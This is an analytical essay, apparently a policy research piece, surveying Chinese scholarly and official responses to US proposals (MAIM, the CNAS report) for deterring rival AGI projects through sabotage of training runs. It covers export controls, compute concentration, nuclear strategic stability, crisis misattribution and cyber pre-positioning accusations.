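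Their example of Cold War thinking is the "AI diffusion" rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 and dropped by the Trump administration in May, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They argue that such blockades speed up a rival's development of its own substitutes. As evidence, they cite DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory whose open model startled American investors, also that January. They write that DeepSeek does not necessarily show that China has broken through the blockade, but that a model anyone can download shows how little a blockade achieves.

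Su and Jia also warn that talk of nuclear-style control may remind poorer countries of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty shut out states that had not yet tested a bomb. Those countries would have a reason to develop AI quickly while the rules were still loose. A standing threat to sabotage whoever comes close to superintelligence might have the same effect, though Su and Jia don't make that connection.

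The article's remedy is its weakest part. Su and Jia accuse American hawks of choosing the Cold War comparison because it rallies voters against China, and some hawks surely do. But Su and Jia then recommend that experts choose comparisons that don't cause panic, such as the internet, electricity, the steam engine and food safety. They also relay a suggestion that AI resembles aspartame and polyethylene because it goes into other products. Choosing a comparison to calm people is no more honest than choosing one to alarm them. Their list also includes biotechnology, which is a less calming comparison because governments keep the most dangerous pathogens in guarded laboratories.

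### AGI as a foundation for other technologies

Unlike Su and Jia, Peng makes the argument in direct reply to the CNAS report, or at least to news coverage of it. In the 看看新闻 video, Peng says that Americans have begun to "weaponise" AGI, meaning that they treat it as something to contain, as they did nuclear arms. Peng argues that nuclear weapons really are weapons, whereas AGI will underlie almost all future technology, much like the internet, which nobody calls a weapon.

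Many people in China share this view of AI. According to the policy journal American Affairs, the most influential Chinese view is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, a position best expressed in Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

This argument only partly answers Stokes. He compared how policymakers should study AGI with how their predecessors studied the bomb, and that comparison does not assume that AGI is a bomb. The internet is also an awkward example, because the Pentagon paid for its forerunner and armed forces now attack one another through it.

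A more serious difficulty is that a foundation for all other technology may be worth more to a rival than any single weapon. If medicine, manufacturing and the armed forces all came to depend on AGI, the first country to have it would gain in all of them, and a frightened competitor would have more reason to interfere. Armies bomb power stations because so much depends on electricity. Peng has a good argument that attacking AGI would be an attack on civilian life, but it does not reassure an American who fears being left behind.

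That conclusion also requires the claim that general-purpose technologies reward slow and widespread adoption more than an early breakthrough. Su and Jia make this claim, drawing on Ding, as does a third Chinese scholar.

### Two paths to AGI

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote a chapter for *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from CISS, the Tsinghua centre. He also published the chapter on the website China-US Focus as *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Both versions came out in June, before the CNAS report, and Lu does not discuss sabotage in either.

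Lu describes the American approach as a "model-centric path" to AGI. A handful of large companies do most of the work, and the government helps by planning, funding basic research and removing obstacles to building enormous data centres. He thinks this is a good way to get quick breakthroughs but that it is brittle, because the country has committed to one technical route and would find it hard to change course if that route stopped yielding progress.

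Lu calls China's approach a "general-purpose infrastructure path". The state builds computing networks and data systems, opens factories and public services to AI trials, and lets several technical routes develop side by side, rather than treating AGI as a single end-point. The expected gain comes from many modest capabilities spreading through the economy. Lu grants that this coordination is expensive and that nobody can say when, or whether, it will produce a breakthrough. He does not say that either path is better.

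Lu writes of "China's pathway toward AGI" and says that China is not betting "exclusively" on cutting-edge models to get there. He is saying that China expects to reach AGI gradually and by several routes, not that it has no interest in AGI.

In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to officials, compares the Americans to Daoists seeking immortality, because they expect their models to reach sudden enlightenment and become gods. He compares Chinese AI to an old craftsman who gets a little better every year at working in mines, ports and hospitals. He suspects that AI's abilities will keep approaching the "singularity", the point at which machines far surpass humans, but never reach it.

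That forecast looks worse now than it did in September 2025. Di supported it with reports that programmers were more productive without AI, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In her introduction to the English translation, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, remarks that Xi Jinping's belief that AI can solve China's problems is just as messianic as the faith in AI found in California.

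### What a threat would have to stop

None of these scholars says what their arguments imply for sabotage, but if China has no single AGI project and recognises no finish line, a threat of sabotage has little to deter.

To deter Beijing, Washington would have to tell it what not to do. A demand not to build superintelligence is clear enough if superintelligence comes from one large programme with a name and a budget, but much less clear if the same officials are funding robots in car factories, language models in hospitals and a national computing network, any of which might contribute. Washington would also have no obvious last moment to act, a problem Stokes himself raises when he allows that AGI may not arrive at an observable point. And Chinese leaders who wanted to comply could not easily show that they had. Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if the other side believes it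 will be left alone when it gives way. If complying means abandoning an entire approach to industry, Beijing may decide that it will never be left alone.

The punishment would also miss much of what China values. If the gains come from using AI, destroying a training centre would leave most of them in place. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models, and a missile could not recall the copies already on computers all over the world. *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (Lu and Cai, 2025) makes a similar point about export controls, arguing that bans on chips and model weights cannot stop open code from spreading because it travels as data.

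Published weights, however, only allow people to run and adapt an existing model. They do not allow anyone to train the next one, and that training is the concern behind MAIM.

Some Americans accept much of the Chinese premise. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has criticised the United States for focusing too narrowly on AGI and praised China for applying AI throughout society, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A country can neglect useful applications and still be right to fear a rival's superintelligence, but the two concerns suggest different priorities. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written by someone who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, goes further and questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

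The disagreement depends on whether AI will speed up its own development. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a project whose AI systems did the research could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. If so, the history of electricity is a poor guide, because power stations did not design better power stations. A country that trailed at the frontier would then fall further behind each month, even if it had adopted AI widely. Su and Jia do not consider this possibility, and Di mentions it as something Americans believe. The Chinese argument is strongest against the claim that AGI at roughly human level would be decisive, and it addresses superintelligence much less.

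### Whether China is pursuing AGI

The inference also depends on a factual claim about China, which outsiders have tried to check.

Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, not to reach AGI. He said national programmes such as "AI Plus" aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, science and government. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reached the same conclusion, and found no sign of heavy investment in an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

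ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* is a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to build AGI. The Skeptic emphasizes a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Premier Li Qiang, after which the government kept talking about AI in phones and computers. The Believer can point to a run of high-level meetings and new investment since DeepSeek's success. ChinaTalk sided more with the Skeptic, finding no concerted push, but objected that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists".

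The CNAS report is the most relevant here because Stokes has good reason to take a Chinese AGI project seriously. He describes four "lenses" for interpreting China's approach, which he thinks is probably a "messy" mixture of all four and still changing. His assessment is less certain than Chan's testimony four months earlier. It is also a poor basis for planning a strike, since a government that cannot tell whether its rival is pursuing AGI will struggle to tell when that rival is about to achieve it.

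Part of the confusion comes from language. Lu says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but in April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). This is the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Su and Jia use it for existing large language models. An American counting uses of the phrase in official documents could therefore mistake plans for chatbots for an AGI programme. A Chinese official could also deny having an AGI programme while funding research that an American would describe as one.

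Xi's instructions can be read either way. Lu and Cai quote him telling the Politburo in April 2025 to emphasise practical applications and, in the same sentence, to use the "new whole-nation system", the official term for concentrating the country's resources on a strategic technology.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Liang of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, as exceptions to a general lack of interest in AGI among Chinese AI companies. In September 2025 Wu told Alibaba's annual conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the eventual goal was superintelligence. Di also accepts that DeepSeek is an exception, although he stresses that Chinese companies give their models away. These exceptions are important because DeepSeek and Alibaba make some of China's best models.

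The state also pays for some research of this kind. CSET agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but denies that it has put less emphasis on AGI as a result. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a city where exposing AI to real-world problems is itself meant to lead to general AI. American Affairs reports a related school of thought, "embodied AI", whose Chinese supporters doubt that bigger language models will ever amount to AGI and expect more from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. China's latest Five-Year Plan mentions embodied AI.

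Di, and to some extent Peng, rely on too sharp a contrast between applications and AGI, since some Chinese researchers see applications as the route to AGI. This view supports the argument against sabotage, because if general intelligence did emerge from thousands of machines at work in Chinese cities, there would be no single building to bomb. But nobody has shown that this route works, and the systems closest to AGI so far have come from training large models on large clusters of chips.

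The evidence is consistent with the Chinese government not having organised a national race to AGI, while a few strong companies race towards it themselves and some public money supports the same goal. That is enough for MAIM to apply, because MAIM is meant to deter any project that might succeed, even one at a single laboratory, whatever the rest of the economy is doing. If Washington threatened Beijing over DeepSeek, Beijing could certainly make DeepSeek stop.

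### Where the computing power is

Although AI is used in many places, training the most advanced models still takes large numbers of specialised chips working closely together at a few sites. This weakens the argument that AI is too dispersed to sabotage.

Su and Jia partly concede this. Near the end of the article, they note that computing power was not a bottleneck for AI until large language models made it one. They use this to illustrate how unpredictable AI is, but do not consider how it affects their comparison with solar power. Earlier, they say that governments should control the components that allow AI to spread and leave finished products alone. This is close to how governments control uranium, and the obvious component to control is the advanced chip.

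AI training is more concentrated in the United States than in China. Chan told Congress that American data centres are reaching a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, while Alibaba planned to spend a little more than $53 billion in three years. If both governments threatened sabotage, the country with fewer, larger sites would have more to lose from any one attack. Chinese strategists might therefore find MAIM more useful than American strategists would, though none of the Chinese writers discussed here says so.

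China's smaller stock of chips makes it vulnerable in another way. American export controls have left its laboratories short of computing power, so they would find it hard to replace a large cluster. Chinese companies have responded by finding ways to train models with less computing power. Lu and Cai say that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a twentieth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. This makes it easier to train a model of a given ability in a smaller building. The laboratories still need big clusters, though, because they and their American rivals use the savings to train better models. Chan adds that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, which uses more electricity, and a site that draws more power is easier to find.

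Government policy is also concentrating some of the hardware. The Five-Year Plan gives central planners more say over where computing centres go, after local governments built too many, and encourages businesses to rent computing from public clouds. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the plan, one contributor interprets this as a deliberate effort to move organisations onto a few very large platforms, such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. The purpose is efficiency. Where Chinese data centres are and how well they are protected are separate questions, but some parts of the "general-purpose infrastructure" that Lu describes matter more than others.

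The one Chinese effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is in semiconductors. Beijing wants a supply chain that American controls cannot cut, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get one. Chan identifies advanced chipmaking as China's main near-term bottleneck. The semiconductor effort is closer than anything in AGI research to the single national project that a saboteur would look for. But sabotaging it would mean attacking an industry that also supplies ordinary electronics, and this would be hard to present as a way of stopping superintelligence.

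The dispersal argument therefore holds against any plan to keep China from becoming powerful through AI, but not against a narrower plan to delay one large training run by several months. No number of strikes on data centres would undo the adoption of AI that had already taken place in China's factories and hospitals. The value of a delay of several months depends on what the attacker would do with it and how the attacked country would respond.

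The openness that Su and Jia, Di and Lu all count on may not last, either. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reports that laboratory leaders said the government had not pressured them to close their models, but Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting advanced models at the time. A laboratory that kept its best model on its own servers would lose the protection of having copies in many places.

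## The argument that threats to strike first make crises more dangerous

Even if a saboteur could reach the right data centre, the threat of sabotage might make two frightened governments quicker to act in a crisis. Chinese scholars of strategic stability have for years studied the related question of whether AI gives one nuclear power a reason to strike first, and several think it does. But they focus on American weapons and worry far more about China's nuclear missiles than about its computers, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to MAIM.

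### MAIM by name

No Chinese scholar of strategic stability appears to have published on MAIM by name. Web searches for likely Chinese translations of the term, such as 相互确保人工智能故障 and 相互确保AI失灵, for *Superintelligence Strategy* under a Chinese title (超级智能战略), and for its authors' names found no such work, although these searches can miss articles held only in academic databases. The closest is the digest by CISS, the Tsinghua centre, which summarised an American paper on MAIM without comment.

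Chinese media took little interest in *Superintelligence Strategy* either. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, gathered more than 60 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Only six dealt with *Superintelligence Strategy*, while the scenario "AI 2027" and an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, got more than 20 each. Duff found that a state-backed think tank, which he doesn't name, had discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. He suggests that deterrence between China and the United States is a more sensitive subject than the technology itself, and a duller one for readers who want to know what AI will do next. Only 43% of the pieces mentioned competition between the two countries, which is a central theme of all four essays and hard to leave out of an article on MAIM.

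Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao's 2025 article, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "How America's AI-enabled arms affect China-US strategic stability"), gives the fullest Chinese account of how AI might unsettle the nuclear balance. Ding works at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang at Fudan University. Their article came out in a journal's second issue of 2025, so they had probably finished it before anyone coined the term MAIM and had no chance to respond to the idea.

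Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, had most of the year to respond to the paper that Eric Schmidt wrote with Hendrycks and Wang. Her footnotes in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (2025), or "Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?", do not cite it. They do cite a 2022 article by Schmidt and a RAND expert's testimony on AGI and national security, so she reads the people behind the idea and either missed the paper or left it out. The other Chinese scholars discussed here respond to the reasoning behind MAIM rather than to the proposal itself.

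### Losing the ability to retaliate

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its deterrent therefore depends on having enough missiles left to hit back after an enemy's attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Ding and Jiang argue that American military AI threatens this capability because it could help American missiles and aircraft get through Chinese defences, help American intelligence find Chinese launchers and submarines, and help American missile defences shoot down whatever China fired in return.

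The three effects multiply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that China has 100 missiles able to reach the United States, that an American first strike would destroy 80 of them, and that missile defences would stop half of the remaining 20. Ten would get through. If better detection let the strike destroy 90, and better defences stopped eight of the remaining ten, only two would get through. Neither improvement looks decisive by itself, but together they cut the retaliation by four-fifths. Chinese leaders would know that an American president might then be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

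Ding and Jiang's evidence is weaker than their logic. They cite a University of Missouri team that trained software to find apparent Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite images, but mobile launchers and submarines are much harder to find than fixed sites. They count the addition of modern data storage to an old American communications system as a sign that AI is spreading into nuclear command. Their most worrying example, stealth drones that secretly drop sensors so that computers can map where mobile missiles patrol, relies on a 2015 academic article.

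Qi Haotian, of Peking University, looks at the same danger from both sides in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. The stronger country sees a chance to remove the other's ability to retaliate, which he calls "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker country, if it doubts that its missiles would survive, faces pressure to "use it or lose it", meaning to fire them before they are destroyed. Qi says only that this could happen "in theory". He proposes the traditional Chinese remedy, that nuclear powers should promise not to use the weapons first.

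Qi does not mention MAIM, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from a similar fear, that superintelligence might let its owner neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. A government that believed this and saw a rival about to build it would be in the position of Qi's weaker country. An advantage of MAIM is that this government could respond by hacking the rival's training run, which is far less extreme than starting a nuclear war.

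But the pressure to hurry remains, because sabotage is useless once the rival's superintelligence exists. A country that hides its missiles on submarines can wait, since it will still have them later. Cai describes a related "window-period anxiety" (窗口期焦虑) in the present rivalry. Americans fear that China will soon overtake them, and Chinese fear that export controls will soon lock them out permanently, so each side can take an aggressive step and believe it is defending itself. She writes that AI makes attack more effective and "not attacking" riskier.

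The victim would also have reasons to act quickly. Chinese officers who found intruders in a large computing centre would have to consider whether they had also entered the networks that carry nuclear orders. Cai points out that hackers can plant back doors in peacetime for use in a war, and that a state may fear losing the means to respond before the fighting starts. An American assurance that the operation concerned only AI research would be hard to verify, and Chinese officers would find it hard to believe after the break-in.

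### Why the nuclear balance might hold

Chinese specialists disagree about whether AI undermines nuclear stability. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in 2020 that AI leaves that stability intact and may even help preserve it.

There are good reasons for their view. A leader planning a disarming strike has to be nearly certain of finding every missile, since even one that survives could destroy a city. Better surveillance does not easily provide that certainty, and the defender can respond with decoys, more launchers or quieter submarines. Even Ding and Jiang make a similar argument about space weapons, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles, which some Chinese specialists think could upset the balance between China and the United States. Ding and Jiang say these weapons may change how countries fight, but that nuclear weapons remain decisive for strategic stability.

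AI could also help the side that fears a surprise attack. Ding and Jiang want China to use it in early-warning and command systems to give leaders more time to decide and reduce the risk that they act on a false alarm. The recommendation is odd because the same article treats AI in American command systems as a cause of nuclear danger. The two positions are consistent only if AI's effect depends on which country uses it or how carefully each country does so.

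If Jia and Wang are right, much of the motive for MAIM disappears along with the danger. A government that could still retaliate after its rival's breakthrough would have less need to stop the breakthrough. However, they were writing two years before ChatGPT, about the military uses of AI that people could then foresee. An argument about better image recognition doesn't address the fear that a superintelligence could find the submarines by some method nobody has thought of. The argument does apply to claims that AGI at about the human level would make an existing nuclear arsenal useless, because human experts in China and the United States have worked on that problem for decades without solving it.

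### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, raises a different danger. She expects AI systems to become more autonomous and harder to understand, so governments may struggle to tell whether a system has malfunctioned, escalated a conflict without orders or been attacked. They may increasingly read hostile intent into a failure. She says this ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis. She is arguing for talks on AI safety and does not mention sabotage as a policy.

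Her point is still awkward for MAIM, because covert sabotage aims to cause malfunctions that look natural. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes covert damage to training runs among the ways to stop a rival.

AI training runs break down often enough that sabotage could pass for an accident. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Engineers trace most such problems quickly. But suppose a Chinese laboratory has ten serious failures a year that nobody can explain, and the government thinks foreign saboteurs cause one more every two years. Any unexplained failure then has about a one in twenty chance of being an attack. If Washington announces that it is ready to sabotage dangerous projects, and Beijing comes to expect five attacks a year,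 the chance rises to one in three, even if the United States has sabotaged nothing.

Nuclear deterrence had false alarms too, but it soon became clear that they were false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong, and was proved right within half an hour when no missiles landed. A ruined training run is harder to explain, because the damage is real whether it came from sabotage or a malfunction, and investigators might argue for months about which it was.

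China could also mistake sabotage for an accident. It would then learn nothing about American resolve and would restart the training run. To deter China, Washington would have to let Beijing know that the failure was deliberate, which would give Beijing something to retaliate against. Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to make the ladder of escalation explicit. Governments can do that for open cyberattacks and bombing, but the covert operations lower on the ladder work partly because nobody admits to them.

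Ding and Jiang give another reason to think that people would misjudge such events in a hurry. American officials promise to keep "a human in the loop" for nuclear decisions, but Ding and Jiang doubt that the human would do much. They cite work at Carnegie Mellon University that cut the time for a military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They also cite operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that picked out suspected militants in Gaza, who said they did little except approve its choices. A machine has few nuclear crises to learn from, and an enemy can feed it false radar signals. Ding and Jiang also fear that American developers will unintentionally build hostility towards China into their systems.

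That last fear is speculative, and the argument concerns AI that helps commanders, whereas MAIM concerns AI still in training. The argument still applies to MAIM if the armed forces use the same models or rent space in the same data centres. If a shared data centre developed a fault during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would hear of it as a military problem, perhaps along with an AI system's estimate of who caused it.

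Xiao's warning that a malfunction could be mistaken for sabotage is about crises, when officials can't wait for engineers to find the cause. The danger is easy to exaggerate in calmer times, when laboratories have good reason to check for a faulty chip before they suspect a spy. Iranian engineers, for example, spent months blaming their own equipment for the damage that Stuxnet was doing.

### A hotline for accidents

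To reduce this confusion, Qi proposes in the same collection that China and the United States set up a channel solely to establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". The two sides would not use it to settle blame or end the crisis. They would exchange a short list of facts: when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident they were about who caused it, whether anyone might have faked the signs, and what they had done to contain it.

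Another contributor, Dong Ting of CISS, uses the Cold War hotline to illustrate the value of such a channel. During the Cuban missile crisis, one message from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy and be decoded. She says the hotline that followed in 1963 gave leaders a few hours to avoid irreversible decisions, although it resolved no dispute between the superpowers. She wants to apply the same idea to faked videos and other disinformation, which often do damage before anyone has established the facts.

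A policy of sabotage would undermine Qi's hotline. If a Chinese official called to ask whether Washington knew anything about a failure in Guizhou, the American official would say no whether or not it was true, so Beijing could not rely on even an honest denial. The Chinese side would also hesitate to report which sector the failure had affected and what it had done to contain the damage, because both details would help a saboteur. The United States and the Soviet Union could use their hotline because neither thought the other was secretly sabotaging its missiles.

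A defender of MAIM might reply that governments could tell each other which facilities were off limits. Ding and Jiang propose something close to this, that China and the United States agree not to carry out "adversarial attacks" (attempts to fool or corrupt the software) on AI in each other's nuclear systems. A supporter of MAIM could consistently accept that promise, because it would still leave commercial laboratories exposed. The promise would be worth having, provided that each side kept its nuclear AI well apart from everything else and the other side could tell that it had.

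Qi gives a reason to expect countries to disagree about where the danger lies. In *超越二元论* (2025), or "Beyond dualism", he sorts countries' dealings over AI by how serious the risk is and how easily people can recognise it. He argues that countries that disagree about how serious a risk is also differ in their willingness to cooperate and the precautions they take, which makes friction more likely. MAIM depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify sabotage. If only one believes this, the other will see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack on a technology company.

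### The advice to arm and to negotiate

Ding and Jiang are equally pessimistic about peacetime. They argue that China has to respond when the United States adds AI to its forces, and they list responses already under way, including the DF-41, a mobile missile with several warheads, better concealment for nuclear forces, and new ways to hunt submarines and jam communications. They present these measures as forced on China by the United States, though an American planner could make much the same argument about China.

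Qi is fairer on this point, describing each side's new deployments as pressure on the other and warning that the two countries may "win the race but lose security". He says that China and the United States act partly out of mutual fear, but that each also hopes AI will shift the balance in its own favour. This differs from the usual account of an arms race, in which both sides only want to be safe and frighten each other by accident. If Qi is right, reassurance will not be enough to stop them.

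Ding and Jiang cite an observation by Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, that governments arm against the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the one they face. Openness can reduce the perceived threat, but Ding and Jiang doubt that much openness is possible with AI. Cold War inspectors counted missiles and visited nuclear plants, whereas military AI consists largely of software, which can go unnoticed in ordinary computing centres and may change soon after inspectors leave. Even an inspector with full access might not be able to tell from a model's parameters what the model would do. The growing number of companies involved also makes arms control harder, since it works best with few parties.

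This makes the inspections that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to get harder, but not impossible. A ban on certain military software would be nearly impossible to check, but a limit on the largest training runs would be easier because those runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Ding and Jiang also overstate their case when they say that engineers' efforts to make AI robust may lead it to hide its intentions. Their own footnote defines robustness as a system's ability to keep working properly under pressure, which is different from deceit.

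They end by advising China to greatly improve its own ability to fight with AI and to lead the search for common rules. To improve that ability, they want better chips, algorithms and command systems, and more thought about "intelligence power" (智权), which they think may decide wars as control of land and sea once did. The rules they want include human control over all nuclear launches, tests of military AI before anyone uses it, and advance notice of sensitive operations. They also suggest that nuclear powers give up "launch on warning", the practice of firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed.

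Plenty of governments arm and negotiate at the same time, and a country that is behind may get better terms once it has something to trade. But the paper itself argues that an arms build-up leads the other side to follow, and it doesn't explain why a Chinese build-up would be an exception. It mentions making up for Chinese weaknesses, but also "overtaking on a bend" (弯道超车), a stock Chinese phrase for using a change in technology to get ahead, and an American reader would notice that second aim.

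Their proposals for talks have some precedent. They cite, among other works, a 2016 article on nuclear stability by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang and Elbridge Colby, who later became the Pentagon's head of policy. Advance notice would be the hardest of their ideas to combine with MAIM, because covert sabotage can't be announced beforehand.

### Rivals that depend on each other

In an earlier essay in English, *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, Cai wrote that the world might already have entered a new cold war driven by AI. By 2025 she was less pessimistic, and thought the two countries would find it hard to sustain a full cold war because they depend on each other too much.

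The "Thucydides trap" in her later title is Graham Allison's name for the tendency of a rising power and a fearful established one to end up fighting. Cai thinks AI makes such a conflict more likely in some ways, because it can shift power within a few years instead of a few decades and because its capabilities are hard to measure. During the Cold War, satellites and inspectors could count warheads and launchers, but no outsider can reliably judge what a rival's AI model can do. She cites a distinction between systems whose behaviour their users don't understand, systems that experts can't analyse, and systems that nobody could explain even in principle. A government that cannot measure its rival's strength may overestimate it and strike, or underestimate it and provoke the rival.

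Three kinds of dependence work against conflict. First, American companies design the best AI chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce them, and China refines the rare earths and provides an enormous market, so a serious conflict would damage everyone's industry. Second, both sides face dangers that would cross borders, such as faked videos, automated cyberattacks and runaway AI. Third, researchers use one another's code, data and tests, which lets people in each country see roughly what the other is doing. Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争), a contest in which each side needs the system they compete in.

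The argument that economic interdependence discourages attacks applies better to bombing than to hacking. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would wreck trade between the two countries and cause share prices to fall sharply, which any president would have to weigh. A covert cyberattack that spoiled a training run would not disrupt supply chains, at least until someone discovered it. Interdependence would then mainly restrain the victim, which might keep silent to avoid alarming its investors and suppliers. A government that really expected its rival's superintelligence to end its independence would also not worry much about economic losses.

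Cai lists loss of control and superintelligence among threats to the survival of all humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues, the Americans who proposed MAIM, also say that a rival's loss of control would endanger everyone, and conclude that each state should be ready to stop the other. Cai concludes instead that even bitter rivals need a minimum of cooperation, such as shared methods for testing models and reports of accidents. She thinks a country that makes its models safer and easier to inspect reduces its rival's fear as well as its own risk. But as she has already said, outsiders can learn little about a model. She calls for new ways to verify claims about AI but does not describe any, and without them a frightened government would have to take its rival's word.

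The restraint that trade places on an attack may also be weakening, partly because of policies Cai herself recommends. She wants China to develop its own chips and large models so that it depends less on others. Her advice is understandable, since the United States has about 74% of the world's advanced AI computing power and China about 14%, according to US Federal Reserve figures she cites. American export controls also push China to become more self-reliant. But if China succeeds, an American president deciding whether to attack a Chinese data centre will have less trade to lose.

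## What the Chinese government and Party say

Chinese officials have said much less than the scholars and commentators. A search of news coverage found no official comment on the CNAS report or on strikes against data centres, and nothing about MAIM from the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry or the Chinese embassy in Washington. The search did not cover the Defence Ministry's or the embassy's own records, so it may have missed a brief remark.

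On 9 September, five days after the CNAS story broke in China, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning took a question about American claims that six Chinese companies had copied American models. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), Mao said she had not read the reports and hoped the United States would act on what the two presidents had agreed. The article does not mention CNAS. Officials may not have been asked about the CNAS report, but with Xi due in Washington two weeks later, they also had the same reason as the scholars to avoid a quarrel, especially over a report that no American official had endorsed.

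Some press articles can be mistaken for an official answer. The one 华侨网 carried quotes no official, but it ends with familiar principles that "the Chinese side has consistently maintained".

However, officials have made their own complaint that is directly relevant to sabotage. The Foreign Ministry happened to repeat it on 27 August 2026, the day CNAS published.

### The National Time Service Center

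Lin Jian, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that day that the United States had attacked China's critical infrastructure to prepare for "large-scale sabotage in the future", as translated in Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). Security specialists call this pre-positioning, in which an intruder enters a network in peacetime and keeps hidden access until a government wants to use it.

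Lin's example was the Chinese Academy of Sciences' National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and broadcasts the country's standard time. Power grids, telephone networks and financial exchanges need clocks that agree to within a tiny fraction of a second. An exchange, for instance, has to establish which of two orders came first. Someone who could corrupt the time signal might disrupt several industries at once.

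The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, said in October 2025 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the centre. By the ministry's account, the operation began in March 2022, when the NSA used a flaw in a foreign phone's messaging service to take data from several employees' phones. From April 2023 the intruders used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024 they used 42 hacking tools against its internal networks and tried to reach the system that sends out precise time from the ground, so that they could disable it later. The ministry did not say that the time signal had ever failed.

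China's national computer emergency response team published a technical report describing the tools to support the accusation. The team attributed them to the NSA partly because some resembled software the agency was already known to use. That is reasonable evidence, but an unidentified group put a large collection of NSA tools online in 2017, so other hackers have had years to study and copy them. Nobody outside China can examine the centre's records.

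If the NSA did break in, its purpose is harder to prove than the break-in itself. Spying on a network and disabling it require much the same access, so it may not be clear which was intended until someone orders an attack.

Lin complained that the United States had never responded. The NSA did give reporters its usual answer in 2025, that it neither confirms nor denies allegations about its operations.

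The time centre has nothing to do with building AI, but a *Global Times* article on Lin's remarks, *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), includes a claim that does concern AI. An unnamed cybersecurity expert told the paper that NightEagle, a hacking group the expert traced to the United States, had been stealing information from Chinese chip, quantum and AI organisations since at least 2023. The expert said that as China's large-model industry grew, the group began sustained attacks on sectors that use such models. The expert described theft, which corresponds to the spying at the bottom of the ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and did not mention damage to any model. No ministry has publicly endorsed the claim.

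### The American accusation and China's denial

Lin was answering a similar American accusation. The day before, the Justice Department and the FBI had announced that, with a court's permission, they had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. They said a state-sponsored Chinese group known as QTFY had built and run the platforms, and that Chinese state hackers had used them against critical infrastructure and other sensitive networks in the United States.

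The most detailed American case concerns Volt Typhoon, a group that Microsoft named and publicly described in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies including the FBI and the NSA said that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies argued that its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war with the United States.

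They also published technical details so that other organisations could look for intruders. The hackers mostly used the networks' own administrative software and brought in few programs of their own, which made them hard to notice and left less for others to examine afterwards.

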